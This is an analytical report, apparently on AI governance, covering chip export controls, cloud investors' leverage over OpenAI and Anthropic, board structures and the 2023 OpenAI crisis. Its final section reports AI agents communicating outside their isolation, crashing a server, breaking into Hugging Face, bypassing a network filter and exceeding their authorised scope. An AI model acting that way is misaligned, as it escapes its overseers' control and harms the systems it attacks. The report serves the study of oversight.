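China has already used its control of mineral exports as leverage. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for American chip controls, and the price of gallium outside China rose sharply. China suspended the ban in November 2025, after President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce. A year later it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*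 (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, notes in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China still has a general licensing requirement and bans sales to American military users. China could restore the full ban by letting the suspension lapse.

The ban was a weak test of whether China could stop the production of AI chips. It applied to exports to the United States, but the H200's processor comes from Taiwan and most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. Gallium is also used mainly in power, radio and optical components, not in silicon processors. Nvidia's data-centre revenue kept rising throughout the year of the ban. The broader mineral controls, which included seven rare earths from April 2025, worked better as a bargaining tool. The Straits Times credits China's export controls with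 helping to make Washington back down in that year's trade war. China may be able to get concessions on chips without stopping their production.

### Market power and the power to forbid a sale

A dominant chip company can charge high prices and choose which customers to serve first, but it rarely wants to refuse a paying customer permanently. A government can't make the chips, but it can forbid their sale. ASML's monopoly lets it set the price of an EUV machine, but the Dutch government decides whether it may ship one to China and has blocked such exports since 2019, after American pressure.

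The United States can regulate foreign companies through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, extended the rule in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

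In November 2026, BIS made it harder for Chinese chip designers to show that chips from foreign factories fell outside the controls. TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, including some smartphone chips, while they applied for American licences, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. The American rule was enough to stop these shipments even though the companies are Taiwanese and South Korean and their own governments also have legal authority over them.

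The current American controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022, and BIS revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded to each round by designing weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

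Washington, Beijing and Nvidia each had to consent to sales of the H200 in China, and each withheld consent at some point. American controls kept the chip out of China until December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion* (2026), the conditions BIS set in January 2026 were that shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the chips faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the United States. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but the buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

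Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong in November, pending permission to enter mainland China. That is four-fifths of the maximum the ten companies could have bought.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason. The halt may not last, because Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hard for the sales, returned as chief executive six days later. Nvidia had also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but the Trump administration never agreed.

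### Does control of chips give control of AI?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that governments can govern compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable because sellers can withhold physical chips from particular buyers. Officials can quantify it by counting chips and measuring their performance. Because few companies supply the chips, a government needs the cooperation of only a handful. The paper suggests these properties could help governments see who is developing advanced AI and influence who gets to build it.

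A government can find a data centre more easily than it can track smuggled chips, because chips are small and exporters can lose track of them after a few resales. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overheads, that would power roughly a million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Any estimate of smuggling is rough, but this amount would be far too large to dismiss as leakage. The largest buyers are fairly easy to watch, since four or five customers bring in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes. The other half comes from many more companies, which are harder to check.

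Renting chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them and appeared to be legal. The 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It didn't expressly address whether a data centre in Malaysia could buy chips and rent out their computing power to a Chinese company. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in October 2026 that such remote access supplied 24% of China's AI compute, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

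BIS moved to close this route on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. Data centres already renting out more than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

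Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. A company at the threshold could repeat that run in about five months, but repeating Grok 4's training at the same rate would take more than 60 years, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its compute.

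BIS may not have the legal authority to restrict these rentals. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered such rentals, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. Enforcement will also depend on foreign data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers and reporting it honestly.

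Export controls don't affect chips that a country has already imported. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 limits, and the United States barred its sale to China in October 2023. DeepSeek still trained V3 on 2,048 of them in 2024. A stockpile becomes less useful as better chips come out, so it probably delays the effect of controls by a few years at most.

Gains in efficiency are a more lasting problem for chip controls. If methods keep improving at their historical rate, a company with a fixed stock of chips could train a model in 2028 that would have needed nearly six times as many chips in 2026. The leaders can apply the same methods to far more chips, so controls can still preserve their lead. But controls can't keep a determined rival below a fixed level of capability for long, so they mainly delay the spread of any particular dangerous ability.

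### Who owns the installed chips

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any of the top American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI measures installed compute in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with an H100's.

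Epoch's count also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If those supplied 24% of China's compute and the chips in Epoch's count supplied the rest, Chinese companies had access to about 7% of the world total. Yet in the summer of 2026, the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were only four to six months behind the best American models. American developers' much larger supply of chips has given them a lead of a few months, although the lead might have been even shorter without export controls.

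The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that train frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented compute as belonging to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or runs products such as Google's and Meta's advertising systems. The owners could therefore shift a lot of existing compute to frontier training or to one favoured developer.

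Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, which would reduce its dependence on its cloud providers but not on TSMC.

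## How investors and cloud companies gain influence over developers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies that also own shares in them, sell their models and build competing ones. These ties give the companies influence, but their rights differ a lot. Some rights let a company block some of a developer's actions, some let it insist on payment or access, and others only let it offer advice.

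### What each kind of deal allows

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the resulting FTC staff report, draws on internal documents up to September 2024. To protect trade secrets, staff removed many details and often did not say which company a term applied to. They took no position on whether the deals were legal.

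The table gives an example of each channel of influence, updated to late 2026.

| Channel | Example | What the partner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic | Profit from growth and sell the shares, but not vote |
| Board and consultation rights | Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI, given up in July 2024 | Advise, and hear about decisions early |
| Cloud commitments | Anthropic's contract with Amazon to 2036 | Demand payment even for unused capacity |
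| Distribution | OpenAI's products, which launch first on Microsoft's cloud | Demand early access; until April 2026, block sales through other clouds |
| Intellectual property | Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models to 2032 | Use the models in its own products |
| Chip supply | Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium accelerators | Refuse or delay orders beyond those it has agreed to fill |

In at least one partnership, the cloud company received advance notice of important decisions and could comment on them. FTC staff do not describe a general power to veto the training or release of a model, although the redacted text might. Microsoft's observer could attend OpenAI's board meetings but not vote. Before that, one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

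Distribution terms can give a cloud partner something closer to a veto. One agreement effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model itself before the model was available on its partner's cloud. The developer also couldn't draw customers to its own service by offering a much better model only there.

Cloud companies also get information about their partners that other competitors can't. At least one could see its partner's weekly revenue. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, which amounts to distillation with the partner's permission. One document describes a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model was competitive.

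Much of the money that cloud companies invested in AI developers came back to them as payment for computing. FTC staff call this circular spending, and it made the investments less risky. One cloud company noted that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in $13.75 billion by October 2024, according to press reports that the FTC cites. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and could build OpenAI's technology into its own products. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, claimed in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work itself.

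Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's model weights and to the code for running and fine-tuning the models under a new agreement announced in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Any API product OpenAI developed with another company still had to run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. But Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, so the earlier terms had evidently restricted Microsoft too.

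OpenAI then turned to Amazon, one of Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing. Amazon promised in February 2026 to put as much as $50 billion into OpenAI, and the two companies enlarged a cloud contract that had been worth $38 billion, according to Index.vn. Microsoft considered suing both companies because it thought their cloud deal might breach its exclusive rights, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Quartz (2026).

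Microsoft gave up its exclusivity with OpenAI in April. Under the published terms (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. The products still launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others.

OpenAI will also pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Under the 2025 terms, these payments would have ended once an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI, but they no longer depend on technical progress. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains. Investors seem to have thought Microsoft got the worse of the deal, since its shares fell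 about 3% that day, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

Microsoft therefore lost its power to block sales through rivals but kept its claims on OpenAI's money and technology. The licence may matter more than the shares. If OpenAI moved far ahead of everyone else before 2032, Microsoft would still have the right to use the models OpenAI was selling, though it might not be able to build the next model itself.

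### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build frontier AI* (2026). Neither company can vote its shares, which gain a vote only when sold to somebody else, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's founders hold just over half the votes on most matters. But Amazon and Google have promised up to $35 billion more between them, and they can withhold it if Anthropic doesn't meet certain conditions, including performance targets in Google's case.

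Anthropic has now committed to spend far more with Google and Amazon than they have invested in it. In the figures available to the FTC, Anthropic had promised to spend roughly one dollar on cloud services for each dollar of investment. By October 2026 it had committed at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon through 2036, or about $5.50 for each dollar the two had invested. Their investments would cover less than a fifth of that spending, so Anthropic will have to get the rest from customers, lenders or other investors.

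Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers total about $900 billion, of which about $70 billion is due within a year. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

Anthropic also needs the cloud companies to reach customers. Businesses can buy its Claude models through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first six months of 2026. The platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and could favour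 their own models. If a platform dropped Claude, some customers would presumably buy directly from Anthropic, but nobody knows how many.

A shortage of compute has already hurt Anthropic. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The German site finanzen.net reports in *Anthropic-IPO* that the company mainly blamed the loss on $5 billion of computing capacity that it had to buy at short notice for much more than it pays under long-term contracts.

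Anthropic has responded to its need for compute by adding suppliers. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX's AI business, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms, but it creates new risks. SpaceX owns xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. Either company can end their agreement, worth up to $45 billion, with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site InterCapital. Anthropic's chips are also less varied than its suppliers. It expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's TPUs, some of it through other providers.

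Amazon and Google would lose a great deal if Anthropic failed. Each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at its November 2026 stock market listing price, and each also expects payments from Anthropic for cloud services. They also use their partnerships to improve and promote their chips. Anthropic helps Amazon design Trainium, and FTC staff found that at least one cloud company wanted to ensure a major developer wasn't training only on a competitor's chips.

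Chip companies also have financial ties to Anthropic. AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and TSMC joined Google and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of shares alongside the listing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). These shares carry no votes either. Broadcom also backs much of the debt in deals where other companies borrow money to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. The first deal raised $35 billion and a second was worth $63 billion, so Broadcom could lose heavily if Anthropic stopped paying.

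### The cloud market and developers with a parent company

A frontier developer needs a cloud provider with a very large number of accelerators, so it may have fewer suppliers to choose from than figures for the whole cloud market suggest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63% of that market. Akimitsu's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, is 1,410, the same as if about seven providers had equal shares, which suggests a reasonable choice of suppliers for cloud computing in general.

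Smaller developers have had less choice. In late 2023 some waited months to rent accelerators, and one cloud company admitted internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups. FTC staff say a cloud company might help its partner by limiting other developers' access, though they don't claim this has happened.

The HHI also does not account for links between the three cloud companies. Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon, already a large investor in Anthropic, has agreed to invest in OpenAI. An investor with a stake in two competitors has less reason to want either to take the other's customers.

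Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Not all of this spending is for AI, but Anthropic's listing, the largest on record, raised only about 15% of that total, even including shares it sold privately at the same time.

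Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory can draw on their parent companies' spending without negotiating a contract or finding investors. xAI has been in a similar position since SpaceX bought it, and SpaceX raised about $86 billion when it went public in June 2026. But a parent company has every power in the table above and more. It can cancel a model, move the researchers or give their chips to another division, and the laboratory has no contract to enforce against it.

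Parent companies don't always put their own laboratories first. Google and SpaceX both sell Anthropic computing capacity that their own laboratories, DeepMind and xAI, could use. Parent companies also rely on outside financing for some of their spending. In October 2026 Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion, and SpaceX signed an equipment lease worth about $40 billion.

### When a new owner changes access

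Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. After SpaceX bought it, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. The purchase meant that OpenAI would be supplying a competitor's product.

That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also sells its models through Microsoft, which builds competing ones. Microsoft brings OpenAI many customers and has a contract that guarantees it access to the models, so Cursor was probably easier to give up.

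Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, could affect far more people. The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026) reports that Nvidia has promised to keep the site open. Nvidia has a good reason to do so, since people who download open models need chips to run them, but it has less reason to make those models run equally well on AMD's chips or Google's TPUs. The site could gradually become more convenient for Nvidia's customers without Nvidia breaking its promise.

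### Do large technology firms control developers?

The evidence suggests that cloud companies do not control OpenAI or Anthropic, in the sense of being able to overrule their leaders. Microsoft had exclusive rights, a large shareholding and the threat of legal action as leverage, but OpenAI still got permission to sell through Microsoft's competitors. Amazon and Google own valuable stakes in Anthropic but have no votes. None of the documents described above shows a cloud company forcing either developer to train, release or withdraw a particular model.

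The claim is stronger if control means being able to do serious damage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could together cripple Anthropic, because it couldn't quickly replace nearly half its revenue and several of its largest sources of compute. But they compete with one another, are bound by long contracts, and would invite an antitrust case by acting together. A single partner has the most power over capacity that Anthropic hasn't yet secured. Withholding that capacity could slow Anthropic's growth without shutting it down.

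"Influence" therefore describes the power of investors and cloud companies over the two leading independent developers better than "control" does. They could gain control if one of the developers ran short of money and had to renegotiate.

### What a fall in investment would do

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks an AI crash would favour the largest companies. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026), he compares such a crash to a railway bust and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The cases of Inflection and Adept support his view, since larger companies hired away their leaders in 2024 when the two firms could no longer keep up. In a crash, cloud companies would also keep the data centres that failed customers had been renting.

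Anthropic's finances show how much an independent developer depends on growth. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said early in 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if it bought compute for tenfold annual growth and got only fivefold. About $452 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic-IPO*. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the proceeds of the listing, come to about $239 billion. It would have to find the other $213 billion over four and a quarter years, or about $50 billion a year. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, about $18 billion a year would be left for everything else, including staff and cloud marketplace fees. Anthropic could perhaps survive that, but a large fall in revenue would force it to ask its suppliers for help.

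A fall in investment could also help some smaller developers. In the simple cost model given earlier, a market can support more developers if each spends less on training, and that spending would fall for everyone if the leaders cut back together. Unused data centres would make compute cheaper to rent, which would help companies that adapt open-weight models or follow a few months behind the frontier.

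If AI investment fell, Amazon and Google would lose value on their shares in Anthropic just as their new data centres lost a major customer. But they could still rely on income from retail, search advertising and other cloud customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on their AI products. A fall limited to AI investment would therefore probably increase concentration at the frontier, because large technology firms could buy struggling developers. A wider recession would weaken those firms as well.

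Investors' caution in the autumn of 2026 was only a mild test of Anthropic's bargaining position. Estimates of a fair valuation for the company fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 dropped 6.4% on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic still sold its shares two weeks later for more than it had first proposed. About a quarter of the money came from seven of its suppliers and partners, who accepted non-voting shares. If other investors had stayed away, those seven could have asked for much more in return.

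## Who makes the decisions inside a frontier developer

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive decides, usually through other managers, which models to train and release. The chip makers and cloud companies that invested in Anthropic in November 2026 bought non-voting shares, so they got no say in who sits on its board. OpenAI and Anthropic have each put a body with a public mission near the top of this chain. The laboratories of Google, Meta and xAI belong to companies controlled by their founders.

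### Who chooses the directors

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The company's board, which the foundation can replace |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the co-founders can outvote other shareholders on the other three | The board; the trust only by changing its four directors |
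| Alphabet (Google) | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes | The board, which Zuckerberg, the chief executive, can replace |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders, with Elon Musk in control | The board, but Musk is the chief executive |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic explains on its website that the PBC form lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. It therefore set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

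The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It can only elect and remove four of the seven directors, who could then outvote the other three. In early October 2026 it had not filled all four seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders and one vacancy. Because the chief executive could break ties, removing Amodei would have taken at least one shareholder-elected director's vote, and two of those three directors were Amodei himself and his sister Daniela, the company's president.

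Since the listing, the seven co-founders have been able to decide who fills the other three seats. Their narrow majority of the votes comes from one special share held by a company called Founder LLC. The founders vote among themselves on how to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four of them can outvote all other shareholders. Based on the prospectus figures listed in *Anthropic-IPO*, the founders' ordinary shares total about 1.7 billion, including some options, or roughly an eighth of the company.

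The trust's own position is harder to judge. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers' account in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a failsafe that allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time. In June, Fortune (2026) still described such an investor "kill switch". But loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter, so it presumably sits in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. Investors can't end the trust without the founders if that agreement counts the founders' special share, but a coalition of large investors could outvote the founders if it counts only ownership.

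Founder control at the other companies is simpler. Page and Brin control Alphabet but no longer run it, so they could replace its chief executive. At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, and nobody inside the company can overrule him for long. Meta resisted shareholder proposals on children's safety for years, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Such control also lets a founder accept a commercial loss without fearing a shareholder revolt. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's safety policy therefore depends unusually heavily on Zuckerberg's judgment.

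### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. At the time, the nonprofit's board controlled a for-profit subsidiary, whose investors had no vote, and the directors had no duty to make money for them. The six directors were Altman; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

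On Friday 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. (TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* counts only three directors behind the firing, probably leaving out Sutskever because he soon changed sides.) Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the firing only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

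Over the weekend, Microsoft, other investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. The directors refused, and late on Sunday they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Many of the signatories owned equity whose value depended on the survival of OpenAI, which was worth more than $80 billion.

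Late on Tuesday the directors gave way and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

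OpenAI's directors appear to have had the authority to fire Altman, but they couldn't make the decision last because the employees could all leave at once and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Microsoft could also supply the chips and already had rights to OpenAI's technology. Without Microsoft's offer, the employees' threat to leave would have been much weaker, since 700 people can't easily find the compute to train a frontier model elsewhere.

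The board's handling of the dismissal made things worse. If the directors had explained their reasons, or prepared Microsoft and a successor, they might have kept some of the staff. The crisis is therefore good evidence that employees and a cloud partner can defeat a board acting without allies, but weaker evidence that they would defeat any board. TIME reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen there. That seems too confident, because directors chosen by the trust could still try to fire Amodei, and his co-founders and staff could still threaten to leave.

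### What the 2025 recapitalisation changed

In 2024 OpenAI's leaders proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. They needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, not to object. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which in this case means all of humanity. After both offices intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The two offices let the revised plan go ahead in October 2025.

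The change benefited investors, who had held rights to a capped share of profits and now own ordinary shares with no cap. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, rather than from the size of its stake. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Holdings that large also give the foundation a financial reason to want the company to grow.

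The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI sets out the foundation's powers:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The memorandum uses the word "sole" only for appointments, which leaves open whether anyone else can remove a director.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
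- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to reduce risk, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its own rights.

OpenAI's directors can balance the mission against profit, like those of any other public benefit corporation, except on safety and security issues. How much discretion this gives them depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Signing a military contract or racing a competitor might or might not count.

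It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a training run. Its remit covers development as well as deployment, and OpenAI promised it an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. But halting a release is the strongest measure the memorandum specifies, and the contract that creates the approval right is not public.

The foundation's and the company's boards have almost the same members. At the time of the deal, every foundation director also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says these directors largely defer to Altman. The memorandum required a second foundation-only director within a year, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September 2026. Two of the foundation's 11 directors are now foundation-only,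 according to the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card*. If Kolter and Christiano wanted the foundation to replace a company director, they would need votes from at least four people who sit on both boards.

The safety committee has used its power, though the public knows this only because of a lawsuit. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company over its change of structure and lost because he had waited too long, and his lawyer plans to appeal (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). Kolter testified at the trial in May that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said its requests for more data had caused delays at other times, and he recalled no pushback. He didn't say which models these were or how long the delays lasted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by legal advocates who had opposed the restructuring, quotes the testimony and counts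 it in OpenAI's favour.

### Who decided the pauses of 2026

As far as outsiders know, some of the most important safety decisions of 2026 never reached OpenAI's board of directors. In May, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another during training and testing began exchanging messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of hacking ability but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

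Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. The committee is made up of part-time directors, and the review found no public evidence that it has its own staff. If the committee didn't know what the responders were deciding in June, it could hardly have overruled them.

On 18 August, after the attack, OpenAI's management announced that it had paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). These decisions fell under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. Management makes the final decision, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's safety committee can review that decision.

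OpenAI's framework, last revised in April 2025, set no safeguards for models at the "critical" level because OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached it. On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as critical in cybersecurity without having added those safeguards, and two days later it began releasing the model. It did restrict Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards.

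Later in September, OpenAI announced another pause, covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, apparently in addition to a run it had already halted. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the decision to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, which leaves that judgment to management.

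OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This probably set OpenAI back more than its other decisions did, because Anthropic had just launched a new model. The report doesn't establish whether Kolter's committee ordered the delay, agreed to it or learned of it afterwards.

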